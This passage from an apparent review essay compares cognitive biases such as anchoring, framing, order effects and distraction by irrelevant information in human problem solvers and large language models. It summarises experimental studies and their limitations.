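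The direction and size of the bias vary even between similar models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. Order matters more when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring models' answers.

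In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), when four judges gave the same verdict in both orders, they agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs. When they flipped, the verdict they gave in the original order agreed with it on 47% to 51%. This lower figure doesn't show that the judges were guessing. A judge that picks a different answer in each order must be right once and wrong once, so we would expect a figure near 50% however much the judge knows. The figure for stable verdicts is more informative, because it means that a judge can give the same answer in both orders and still be wrong about a third of the time.

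*Tampered ML* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that flips are guesses. In the study, models had to choose between a sound piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose the sound version in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.7 then read the explanations that came with the correct choices in these cases. By its assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the flaw in 92.0% of its explanations, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. The models could therefore find the flaw, but the order affected whether they found it or acted on it. Some models also reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound version came second, even when they chose correctly in both orders.

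### Batteries of bias tests

Researchers have also given models the kinds of problems psychologists use to study bias in people. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski used trick questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. As models grew larger, they made more of these human-like errors, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them. A bias in one generation of models may therefore be absent from the next.

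Later test batteries cover more biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and stereotyping. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios with blanks. In one, a skilled tradesperson wants to know what a building tool usually weighs, with the trade and the tool left blank. A program filled in each scenario in 25 ways, and the researchers presented every version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts per model. Some models were tested at several temperatures, bringing the total to about 2.8 million responses.

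The models answered freely. A second program then searched each response for the possible answers and checked whether the words around them were approving or disapproving. It classed the response as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The score was the share of biased responses:

| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Confirmation | Stereotyping | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.9% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
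| GPT-4.1 | 21.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% | 47.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3% | 25.5% | 13.6% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.7% | 70.4% | 59.7% | 57.2% | 57.3% |

The paper's headline range, 17.8% to 57.3%, runs from the best model's average to the worst model's. These figures include "biased" answers that a model could give by chance. For example, one stereotyping item asked whether a casually dressed man, a formally dressed man or either was more likely to be a photographer. A model that picked at random would give the "biased" answer a third of the time.

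Some of the items also use a doubtful standard for what counts as bias. In one of the paper's examples, one person wears overalls and the other a shirt and dress trousers, and the reader knows that one is an electrician and the other a therapist. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the person in the shirt is the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence of who does which job. In another example, a player can take 100 coins or gamble on an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but preferring the certain 100 is a matter of taste unless the player has agreed to maximise the average.

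*CogBias*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), provides a better baseline. Each item comes in two versions, one with a possible bias trigger and one without, and the score depends on the difference. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on material from four existing collections.

In comparisons such as a choice between two products, swapping the options changed the preference in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen, though this part of the test had only 100 items. On opinion questions, all three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of an order effect than a direct swap, because it assumes that the first option was no more appealing than the others.

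In the collection that includes anchoring, models give a judgement on a scale from 0% to 100%. Adding the trigger lowered the average answer by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These small average shifts are hard to interpret because the items mix anchoring with three other biases, including a reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it, and large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

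### One anchoring item, step by step

The simplest anchoring test for a model copies the wheel-of-fortune experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran on people. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tells the model that a roulette wheel landed on 10, asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than 10, and then asks for a best guess. A second prompt is identical except that 65 replaces 10.

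Valencia-Clavijo does not wait for the model to write an answer. A program reads off the probability the model gives to every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and uses them to calculate an average answer. Here is the calculation with invented probabilities and only three possible answers:

| Possible answer | Probability after 10 | Probability after 65 |
|---|---|---|
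| 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Average answer** | **24%** | **35%** |

The average answer after the anchor 10 is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. After the anchor 65, it is 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 35. The average moves by 11 points, which is 20% of the 55-point distance between the anchors. In the human experiment, the median estimate moved by 36% of that distance.

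This design works whether or not the model knows the right answer, because the wheel shouldn't affect its answer in either case. Knipper and colleagues used a different design for anchoring. In one example, they tell the model that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and ask how many people live in the state. They count an answer in the hundreds of thousands as biased, because the true figure is over 20 million. But without a version that omits the 130,000, we can't tell whether a model was anchored or just didn't know the population.

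Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Most answers moved towards the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models. All six are several generations old, so these results mainly illustrate the method.

A model's own earlier output can also anchor its later judgements. Valencia-Clavijo describes work by Stureborg and colleagues in which models rated several qualities of a text in turn, and the earlier ratings influenced the later ones.

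### Anchors in price negotiations

In a negotiation, the opening offer can act as an anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*. One model acted as the seller and another as the buyer of 161 products from online adverts, and each had a target price. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open with an offer above its target. In others, they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

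In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. With no special instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150. When told to open high, the seller started at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450. The buyer paid $300 more, which is 29% of the $1,020 gap between the two targets.

Converting the researchers' scores in the same way gives the average extra cost to each buyer, as a share of the gap between the targets:

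| Buyer | High opening offer | High opening offer and a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 18% | 0% |

Takenami and colleagues concluded that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. This was true of QwQ with or without the warning. OpenAI's o1, run at high reasoning effort, did better than GPT-4o only with the warning. QwQ is the more informative case because its developers built it from Qwen2.5.

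Knipper and colleagues tested 32-billion-parameter versions of the same pair in their battery. QwQ gave anchored answers 22.4% of the time and Qwen2.5 27.7%, so reasoning may have helped a little there too. But across all 45 models, whether a model was designed to reason explained less than 1% of the variation in anchoring scores.

The buyer can also learn something from a high opening offer about what the seller hopes to get, which isn't true of an irrelevant number like the result of spinning a wheel. The instruction to open high may have made the seller bargain harder later, so the higher final price may reflect both the anchor's effect on the buyer and a change in the seller's behaviour.

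### Wording

Reasoning helped more with framing. In the battery by Knipper and colleagues, it explained about 21% of the variation in framing scores. One of their examples offers two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is the better choice, because an 11% mortality rate means an 89% success rate. A model that writes out its reasoning can do this subtraction and compare the two success rates, as the invariance standard requires. No such simple step removes the influence of an anchor, which may be why reasoning made so little difference to anchoring.

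Single words in a question can also bias the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes experiments by Shafiei and colleagues with maths problems that compare two quantities. Models leaned towards whichever word the question used ("more", "less" or "equal"), although the questions were logically equivalent and had a definite answer. This is a clearer error than most framing effects in people, which usually concern preferences.

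Models can also change how a text is framed for readers when they summarize it. In the study by Alessa and colleagues, about 22% of summaries had a different tone from the original text, such as neutral instead of positive. GPT-4o-mini classified the tone, so some of these differences may be classification errors.

### How closely the errors resemble people's

Many of these papers describe models' biases as human-like, but few tested people on the same items. Knipper and colleagues had no human group, so their results don't show whether an anchoring score of 21% is better or worse than a person's. Takenami and colleagues compared their simulated negotiations with published studies of people. Valencia-Clavijo cites two other studies. Suri and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human participants and found anchoring in the models' estimates. Cui and colleagues found that models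 reproduce several human biases, but not always at the same strength.

A model may also have learned how people answered in famous experiments such as the wheel-of-fortune study, which appears in many textbooks and articles. It could then give a high estimate after a high number because it is repeating the published result. Or it could recognise the trick and give the textbook answer, which would hide a bias that appears in less familiar problems. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo left the original item out of the totals and used questions about other groups of countries with different pairs of numbers. But these questions keep the same sentence structure, so they only reduce the problem. Knipper and colleagues wrote new scenarios, which should be less vulnerable to it.

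Models don't always behave like people. Takenami and colleagues cite a study of property valuation in which knowing about anchoring did not protect people from it. In their own negotiation experiments, a warning reduced anchoring in every model they tested and, on average, removed it in QwQ.

Song and colleagues report that old information interferes with newer information much more in models than in people. If a prompt gives a value and then updates it, for example, a model may return the outdated value. This is a failure to retrieve the latest fact, although it looks like primacy. A juror who gives too much weight to the opening speech may still remember the closing one perfectly well.

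There is less evidence on whether models revise their beliefs as people do. When Paruchuri and colleagues showed models three medical passages in turn, Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least two different answers in 45% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. New evidence should sometimes change an answer, so these figures alone don't show that the models overreacted to the latest passage. A test of the belief-adjustment model would also need to measure how strong each passage seemed on its own, as the experiment with physicians did, and compare the final beliefs in both orders.

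## How irrelevant information affects human problem solving

Adding a distractor to a problem, like reordering its premises, does not change the answer. Psychologists have mostly studied distractors in arithmetic word problems. Children who struggle with these problems also seem to struggle to put irrelevant material out of mind. The evidence that an unneeded number makes a problem harder is much more mixed.

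### Where an unneeded number can enter

Jaffe (2024), in *Inhibition Is Key*, gives an example in which Mary has 22 seashells and finds 8 more seashells and 6 rocks at the beach. How many seashells does she have now? The answer is 30, but someone who uses every number will say 36. The six rocks can cause trouble at each step:

| Step | Correct solution | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Take in 22, 8 and 6 | The 6 takes up space in working memory |
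| Picture the situation | Keep shells and rocks apart | Treat them all as "things Mary has" |
| Select quantities | Keep 22 and 8 | Keep the 6 because it is in the text |
| Choose operations | Add once | Add twice |
| Calculate | 22 + 8 = 30 | 22 + 8 + 6 = 36 |

The answer 36 doesn't show which step failed, because a child who gives it may have pictured the beach correctly but been unable to disregard the rocks, or may never have pictured the beach at all. Many pupils learn the shortcut of looking for a word that suggests an operation, such as "more" for addition, and applying that operation to all the numbers. Jaffe cites an analysis in which looking for such keywords was enough to solve over 90% of textbook problems. Most textbook problems also contain no irrelevant information, so pupils rarely find out that the shortcut can fail.

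### Children who remember the wrong details

The best-known study of children's difficulty with irrelevant material is *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information* by Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999). They selected 15 poor problem solvers and 18 good ones, with similar vocabulary scores, from 300 Italian fourth-graders. Each child heard 12 word problems and, after each one, tried to recall only the relevant information. The children later solved the same problems from a booklet.

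In one problem, four good friends go to a pizzeria, and each buys a pizza and a drink. The prices and the number of friends are relevant, but it doesn't matter that they are good friends or that they eat at a pizzeria.

Some months later, the researchers gave the children six new written problems and asked them to underline what they needed to solve them. These are the average results for both tasks:

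| | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 12 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Relevant information underlined | 95% | 99% |
| Irrelevant information underlined | 31% | 21% |

The poor solvers recalled fewer relevant details and more irrelevant ones. They were nearly as good at underlining what was relevant, and the groups' underlining did not differ significantly. But only 32 children remained in the study by then, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They acknowledge that a slight tendency to select irrelevant information may have contributed to the recall results.

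### Weak inhibition

Passolunghi and colleagues explain these results by weak inhibition, a reduced ability to make information less accessible once it is no longer needed. A reader has to take in the whole story before deciding what matters, so the pizzeria enters working memory along with the prices. Good solvers then suppress it, but in poor solvers it continues to compete with the prices.

The strongest evidence for this comes from memory tests with no arithmetic. In one, the children judged whether sentences were true and then tried to recall the last word of each. Out of 18 last words, the poor solvers recalled an average of 10.5 and the good solvers 13.2. But the poor solvers also gave 3.6 words from elsewhere in the sentences, compared with 1.1 for the good solvers, so both groups produced about 14 words in total. The groups scored the same on an ordinary test of repeating lists of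 words.

In another test, the children heard strings of four words, tapped the table whenever they heard an animal, and tried to recall only the last word of each string. Animal names were the easiest words to remember, but they were also the most common wrong answers. Forgetting doesn't easily explain this, because a child who had lost track of the words should have made more mistakes with the weakly remembered ones.

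Passolunghi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. Poor solvers might remember the relevant information less well and so find it harder to tell apart from the rest, or they might lack the attention that inhibition requires. The study also compared two groups of children without varying the problems, so it doesn't show that the irrelevant details caused any wrong answers. A child who doesn't understand a problem may remember the pizzeria because they don't know which details matter.

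A much larger study gives only partial support to the idea that memory is the main difficulty. *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016) followed 701 second-graders over a school year to see which abilities predicted their success on problems with and without irrelevant information. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find patterns and relations in material such as diagrams, was particularly important for problems with irrelevant information, but working memory was no more important for these problems than for the others. Some children may therefore fail because they can't work out how the quantities are related, and so can't tell which information to ignore.

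### Does an unneeded number make a problem harder?

Researchers have to compare problems with and without distractors to find out whether the distractors cause errors. In *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) report that extra information lowers accuracy because students believe they should use every number. Jaffe cites several studies in which irrelevant numbers hurt performance considerably while irrelevant words made little difference.

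The position of irrelevant information can also affect performance. Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, tested 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics and found this effect even after controlling for arithmetic, reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and school grade. Wang found no significant evidence that the effect depended on any of these factors.

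But one of the larger experiments found no effect of irrelevant numbers. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six a written test of 48 problems. These were bare sums, ordinary word problems, and word problems with one irrelevant number. Hickendorff matched the calculations across the three types and varied which stories contained the extra number, so that one unusually hard story could not distort the comparison.

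Hickendorff found that problems with an irrelevant number were not significantly harder than ordinary word problems, overall or in any grade. If the number had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one she found would occur by chance about 42% of the time. The extra number also did not hurt pupils with weaker reading, reasoning or working memory significantly more than other pupils. A strict version of the inhibition account would predict a larger effect for some of these pupils, although Hickendorff did not measure inhibition itself.

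Differences between the studies might reconcile these results. The children in the Italian study heard each problem once before trying to recall it, whereas the Dutch pupils had the text in front of them and could check what a number referred to. Poor solvers could therefore remember more irrelevant details without being misled by them on a written test. The Dutch problems also contained only one irrelevant number each, and several might have hurt performance more.

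Hickendorff suggests that teaching also matters. Dutch schools mostly use Realistic Mathematics Education, which presents mathematics through realistic situations, so the pupils may have met a wider variety of problems than children elsewhere. This fits the explanation that pupils make mistakes because they expect to use every number. Pupils who followed that rule would have failed the Dutch problems with an extra number, so few can have relied on it. But Hickendorff recorded only the pupils' answers, not their methods, and did not test children taught in any other way.

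### Sixteen sketches and a lift

Adults solve simple word problems well, so researchers have looked for subtler effects in them. In 2010, Mattarella-Micke and Beilock asked people how many feet an architect travels if she picks up 16 sketches and takes a lift up 7 floors, each 9 feet tall. The answer is 7 × 9 = 63. The number of sketches is irrelevant, but because 16 is the sum of 7 and 9, it might prompt people to add instead of multiplying. People made more errors when the irrelevant number was this sum and the architect picked up the sketches than in the other versions, such as one in which she set them aside. The increase was only about 5%, and the two experiments had just 38 and 21 participants.

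Jarosz and Jaeger (2018), in *Inconsistent operations*, proposed that the words caused the errors. "Picked up" suggests addition, which people sometimes confuse with multiplication. "Put down" suggests subtraction, which might interfere with division, since division can be done by repeated subtraction. In three experiments with 66 to 100 people each, they found no such effect on multiplication. But people made more division errors when the story separated the irrelevant objects from the main character, as when a tour guide puts down 15 maps before collecting payment from a group. This remained true when the researchers removed the irrelevant numbers and kept the words, so the numbers can't have been the cause.

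Neither finding survived in the larger experiments that Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *When Does the Story Matter?*, ran with 205 and 359 students:

| Irrelevant objects | Errors, first study | Errors, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the main character | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Separated from the main character | 9.1% | 8.8% |

These figures combine multiplication and division, but the researchers found no significant effect on either operation alone. The kinds of mistakes people made are also evidence against both theories. Of the 1,463 errors the researchers could classify, only 28 involved adding or subtracting. The most common mistake, with 706 cases, was multiplying instead of dividing, probably because the test had twice as many multiplication problems as division problems.

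In their second study, Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also compared an irrelevant number with the word "some", as in "put nail polish on some fingers". People made errors on 5.4% of multiplication problems with the number and 4.6% with the word. This difference just reached statistical significance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. If irrelevant numbers do cause skilled adults to make more errors on problems this easy, they add less than one error per hundred problems.

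### How old is the captain?

Sometimes every number in a problem is irrelevant. In a French example from around 1980, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and pupils have to give the captain's age. Of 97 primary-school pupils, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers of animals. Researchers call questions like this "age of the captain" problems.

Jaffe quotes a pupil's reasoning on a similar problem from a 1988 study by Reusser. In the problem, a shepherd has 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and the pupil has to find the shepherd's age. The pupil tried 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 and rejected both as too old, then divided 125 by 5 and decided that the shepherd was probably 25.

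This pupil knew roughly how old a shepherd could be and used that knowledge to reject two answers, so the pupil was thinking while calculating. However, the pupil never questioned whether the problem had an answer.

Some researchers reply that pupils are following classroom conventions, an unwritten agreement they call the didactical contract. Under this contract, every problem has one answer, which the solver must find by a calculation that uses all the numbers. A pupil who has solved hundreds of problems like this has good reason to expect the next one to work the same way, just as a listener reasonably expects a speaker's remarks to be relevant.

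Schools seem to reward this expectation. Jaffe describes a seven-month observation in which two teachers discussed whether the answer made sense in the story for fewer than 5% of the problems they covered. In another study, trainee teachers gave higher marks to unrealistic answers that followed the contract than to more realistic ones.

The expectation that every number in a problem should be used can persist into college. Jaffe tested 105 American undergraduates on word problems that broke the usual conventions, either by including an irrelevant number or by using "more" in a subtraction problem and "less" in an addition problem. The students did significantly worse on these than on conventional problems. In interviews, the vast majority said they believed that certain words go with certain operations and that solvers should use all the numbers, and they recalled lessons that may have taught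 them this.

The classroom explanation makes the pupils' answers more reasonable, but a pupil who has learned to assume that every number matters will still go wrong on Mary's seashells, which is an ordinary solvable problem. If pupils are following a convention, teachers could teach them to check by including problems with irrelevant numbers or no answer. Such practice might help less if the inhibition account is right and pupils can't suppress what they have read.

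### Experts and marbles

Mathematicians are unlikely to believe they must use every number, but the objects in a story can mislead them too. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes experiments by Gros, Sander and Thibaut (2019) with problems like this one. Paul has 14 marbles, some red and the rest blue. Jolene has as many blue marbles as Paul, and two fewer green marbles than Paul has red. How many marbles does Jolene have?

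Jolene has 14 − 2 = 12 marbles, because she has as many blue marbles as Paul and two fewer green ones than he has red ones. But people tend to think of a collection as a set of groups to count separately. If the problem also said that Paul had 5 red marbles, they would typically work out that he has 9 blue ones, that Jolene has 3 green ones, and that she has 9 + 3 = 12 in total. The 5 is unnecessary, but this method depends on it, so the problem can seem to have no solution without it.

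The researchers gave people problems without the extra number, showed them the one-step solution, and asked whether it was correct or the problem was unsolvable. They also used problems about heights that required the same arithmetic. In one, a cartoon character standing on a table reaches a height of 14 cm, and another character, who is 2 cm shorter, climbs onto the same table. Most people picture heights along a single line, which makes it easy to see that the second character reaches 12 cm without knowing the table's height.

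In the first experiment, 85 adults who had not majored in mathematics were much more accurate on problems like the one about heights than on problems about collections, weights and prices. The second experiment found a smaller gap among 25 mathematics experts. All the experts had passed the highly selective entrance exam of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, but they still rejected the correct solution to almost a quarter of the problems about collections, weights and prices. These problems contained no irrelevant numbers, but the experts' everyday knowledge of marbles seems to have made them look for a quantity they didn't need.

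### An irrelevant premise in deduction

Irrelevant premises also complicate the evidence for mental model theory. In the two-layout version of the earlier fork-and-knife problem, the plate is to the left of the cup, which is enough to put the fork to the left of the knife. The premise that the cup is to the right of the spoon is therefore irrelevant. In the one-layout version, solvers need every premise. If people find the two-layout version harder, they may be struggling with the second model, as model theorists believe, or just with the irrelevant premise.

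Schaeken, Girotto and Johnson-Laird (1998), in *The effect of an irrelevant premise on temporal and spatial reasoning*, separated these explanations by adding an irrelevant premise to problems with only one model. For example, if the cup were instead to the left of the spoon in the two-layout version, the spoon would have a definite place but still be irrelevant. Problems with several models were still harder than these one-model problems, so the irrelevant premise could not explain the whole difference.

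In Van der Henst's experiment on premise position, the irrelevant premise did no harm when it came last. So an irrelevant premise may matter mainly when it comes early, because people then have to build on it before they can know that it is irrelevant.

### The dilution effect

Irrelevant details can also weaken a judgement based on good evidence. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. In their experiments, people made less extreme predictions about a person when they read uninformative details alongside informative ones.

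Bayes' rule shows why this is an error. The juror in the earlier example started at 50% and moved to 80% after testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose the juror also learns that the defendant drinks tea, which is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. This fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds are 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, and the probability stays at 80%. But a juror who averages the two pieces of evidence, counting the testimony as 80% and the tea as 50%, ends up at 65%. The belief-adjustment formula can't explain dilution, because evidence with a score of zero leaves the current belief unchanged.

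Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to have to justify their predictions showed a larger dilution effect, so thinking harder about the evidence doesn't necessarily help people ignore irrelevant details. They may have tried to take everything into account, including those details. People may also assume that an experimenter wouldn't mention a detail unless it mattered, much as pupils assume that a teacher wouldn't give them a number they don't need. If so, part of the dilution effect comes from a habit that is sensible in conversation, and the effect should shrink when people know that nobody chose the details for their relevance.

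## How irrelevant information affects language models

Like some pupils, language models solve word problems less reliably when the text includes a fact they don't need. A distractor can affect a model in several ways:

- The model uses the irrelevant fact in its answer, for example by counting Mary's six rocks as seashells.
- The model spends effort on the irrelevant fact but still answers correctly.
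- The input becomes so long that the model overlooks a relevant fact.

A score alone doesn't distinguish between these, and it doesn't measure wasted effort at all. The earliest well-known experiments added only one sentence to a short problem, so overlooked facts are unlikely to explain the results.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K collection and added one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station every day.

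The researchers used templates to vary the topic of the sentence, the person in it and the size of its number. They then tested 4,000 of the resulting problems, mainly on Codex, an early OpenAI model, with four ways of prompting:

| Prompting method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Solved with every sentence tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, after a solved example | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
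| Chain of thought, no example | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Writing a Python program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |

The results in the last column look worse than they are, because each original problem had an average of about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 98% of the time, with errors falling at random, would solve all 40 versions of only 45% of the problems.

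The first column also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of the methods had already solved. Chain of thought solved only about 60% of the wider set from which these problems came. Some of the drop might therefore have followed any change to the text, even a harmless one.

Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this problem. These are the scores for chain of thought with a solved example:

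| Feature of the sentence | More distracting | Less distracting |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Related to the problem: 63.1% | Unrelated: 80.7% |
| Person | Linked to a character, such as Jeanne's father: 68.3% | Someone new: 76.6% |
| Number | Within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or solution: 70.2% | Much larger or smaller: 74.6% |

Topic mattered most. When Codex split the problem into smaller questions, topic still made a difference of nearly 13 percentage points, but the person and the number made hardly any.

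A distractor could also cause an error without its number entering the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The irrelevant detail is that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With chain of thought, Codex ignored the 10 but counted one bar every month and answered $96. When it split the problem into smaller questions, it used the 10 and answered $960.

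Codex solved 99.7% of these problems at least once when the researchers sampled 20 chains of thought for each.

Shi and colleagues cite the Italian study of poor problem solvers as evidence that irrelevant information also affects people. But they gave their own problems only to models, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

### Kiwis that are smaller than average

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested language models on math problems with irrelevant clauses that sound as if they might matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

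Irrelevant clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models mostly match problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally. They found that models tended to turn statements into calculations regardless of their meaning, often multiplying at any mention of a discount.

Another explanation is that the models reasonably treated the clause as if it had a purpose. Someone who mentions that some kiwis are small may mean that the small ones shouldn't be counted. Researchers have similarly defended pupils who use every number in a problem.

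One of the Apple team's own results counts against this defence. The team showed models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause, then gave them a new problem of the same kind. Llama 3 8B did no better than without the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If these models had merely assumed that every fact mattered, the examples should have corrected them. But both models are small and may be poor at learning from examples.

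### Checking that the clause is irrelevant

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the defence more directly. Apple had not released its problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions. With all of these clauses, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. With these clauses, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was at most two percentage points lower than without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the models had made a sensible judgement about ambiguous problems.

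Some of the rejected clauses are ambiguous. In one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could well alter the total. But the audit also rejected a clause about last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore when working out today's cost. The audit may therefore have removed some fair but tempting distractors along with the unfair ones.

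A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only weakly on which to keep. The drop in accuracy was close to zero with either model's selection. This is good evidence that these models can ignore clearly irrelevant facts in school maths, but it doesn't show that every error on the rejected problems was reasonable.

Giving the disputed problems to people would help settle the question, but neither team did. If most adults also subtracted the small kiwis, the model's answer would look more like a normal reading of the problem. The study of Dutch pupils doesn't provide this comparison because it used different problems.

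Mirzadeh and colleagues also based their conclusion on a drop in scores when they changed the names and numbers in problems. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that some of the new numbers were larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. For one problem, it estimates that this alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's success rate from 86.6% to 82.1%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with downloadable weights and found a statistically significant change in only half. These criticisms weaken the wider argument about reasoning but don't concern the added clauses.

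### Writing better distractors by machine

Other researchers have tried to make distractors harder to spot. *GSM-Plus*, a 2024 collection of problems, added irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that these sentences significantly lowered the scores of leading models.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, object that templates produce distractors that are off topic or follow an obvious pattern. A model that learns to skip any sentence about humidity, for example, hasn't learned to judge relevance. Their method uses language models in five steps:

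1. Add a condition that leaves the solution unchanged.
2. Check that it introduces a new quantity or relationship.
3. Check that it makes the problem harder.
4. Check that it fits the story and concerns things already in it.
5. Check that it doesn't create ambiguity or give away its own irrelevance.

If a condition fails a check, a model explains why and tries again. In one resulting problem, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each. The distractor is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. This fits naturally in the problem, but Albert has no medium pizza, so he still eats 48 slices.

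This saves the work of writing new solutions, but the method depends on models to decide what is irrelevant. The two auditing models disagreed, which suggests that people should check the results.

### More distractors and longer solutions

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controls the exact number of distractors by building each problem as a network of quantities. For example, one quantity might be the number of supermarkets on a campus, and another might be one more than that. The solution follows a single path through the network, so the researchers could add distractors off that path without changing the answer. They tested six models on problems that took two to five steps, with 1 to 15 distractors.

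All six models became less accurate as the number of distractors grew, particularly on longer problems. This is the share of five-step problems in which every calculation was correct:

| Model | One distractor | 15 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% |

These scores are low partly because a single wrong step made the whole solution count as wrong, and because the problems used arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by five counts, so 4 × 4 is 1. Final answers were right more often, but they also became less accurate with more distractors.

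A separate score measured whether a solution used all the necessary quantities and no others, regardless of arithmetic errors. This score also fell, so the distractors affected which quantities the models used, not only how well they calculated.

Yang and colleagues describe the growth in errors as a power law, with the error rate proportional to the number of distractors raised to some exponent. For Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, they give an exponent of 0.49, which would multiply the error rate by about 3.8 between one and 15 distractors. But the figures in the table imply an increase from 57% to 81%, a factor of about 1.4, so the downward trend in accuracy is more reliable than the formula.

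### Unconnected rules and contradictions

Irrelevant rules lowered accuracy much less in a benchmark from November 2026. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 models with downloadable weights a chain of four "if" rules written in meaningless words, mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models lost little or no accuracy with 32 irrelevant rules, and several scored 100% with 128.

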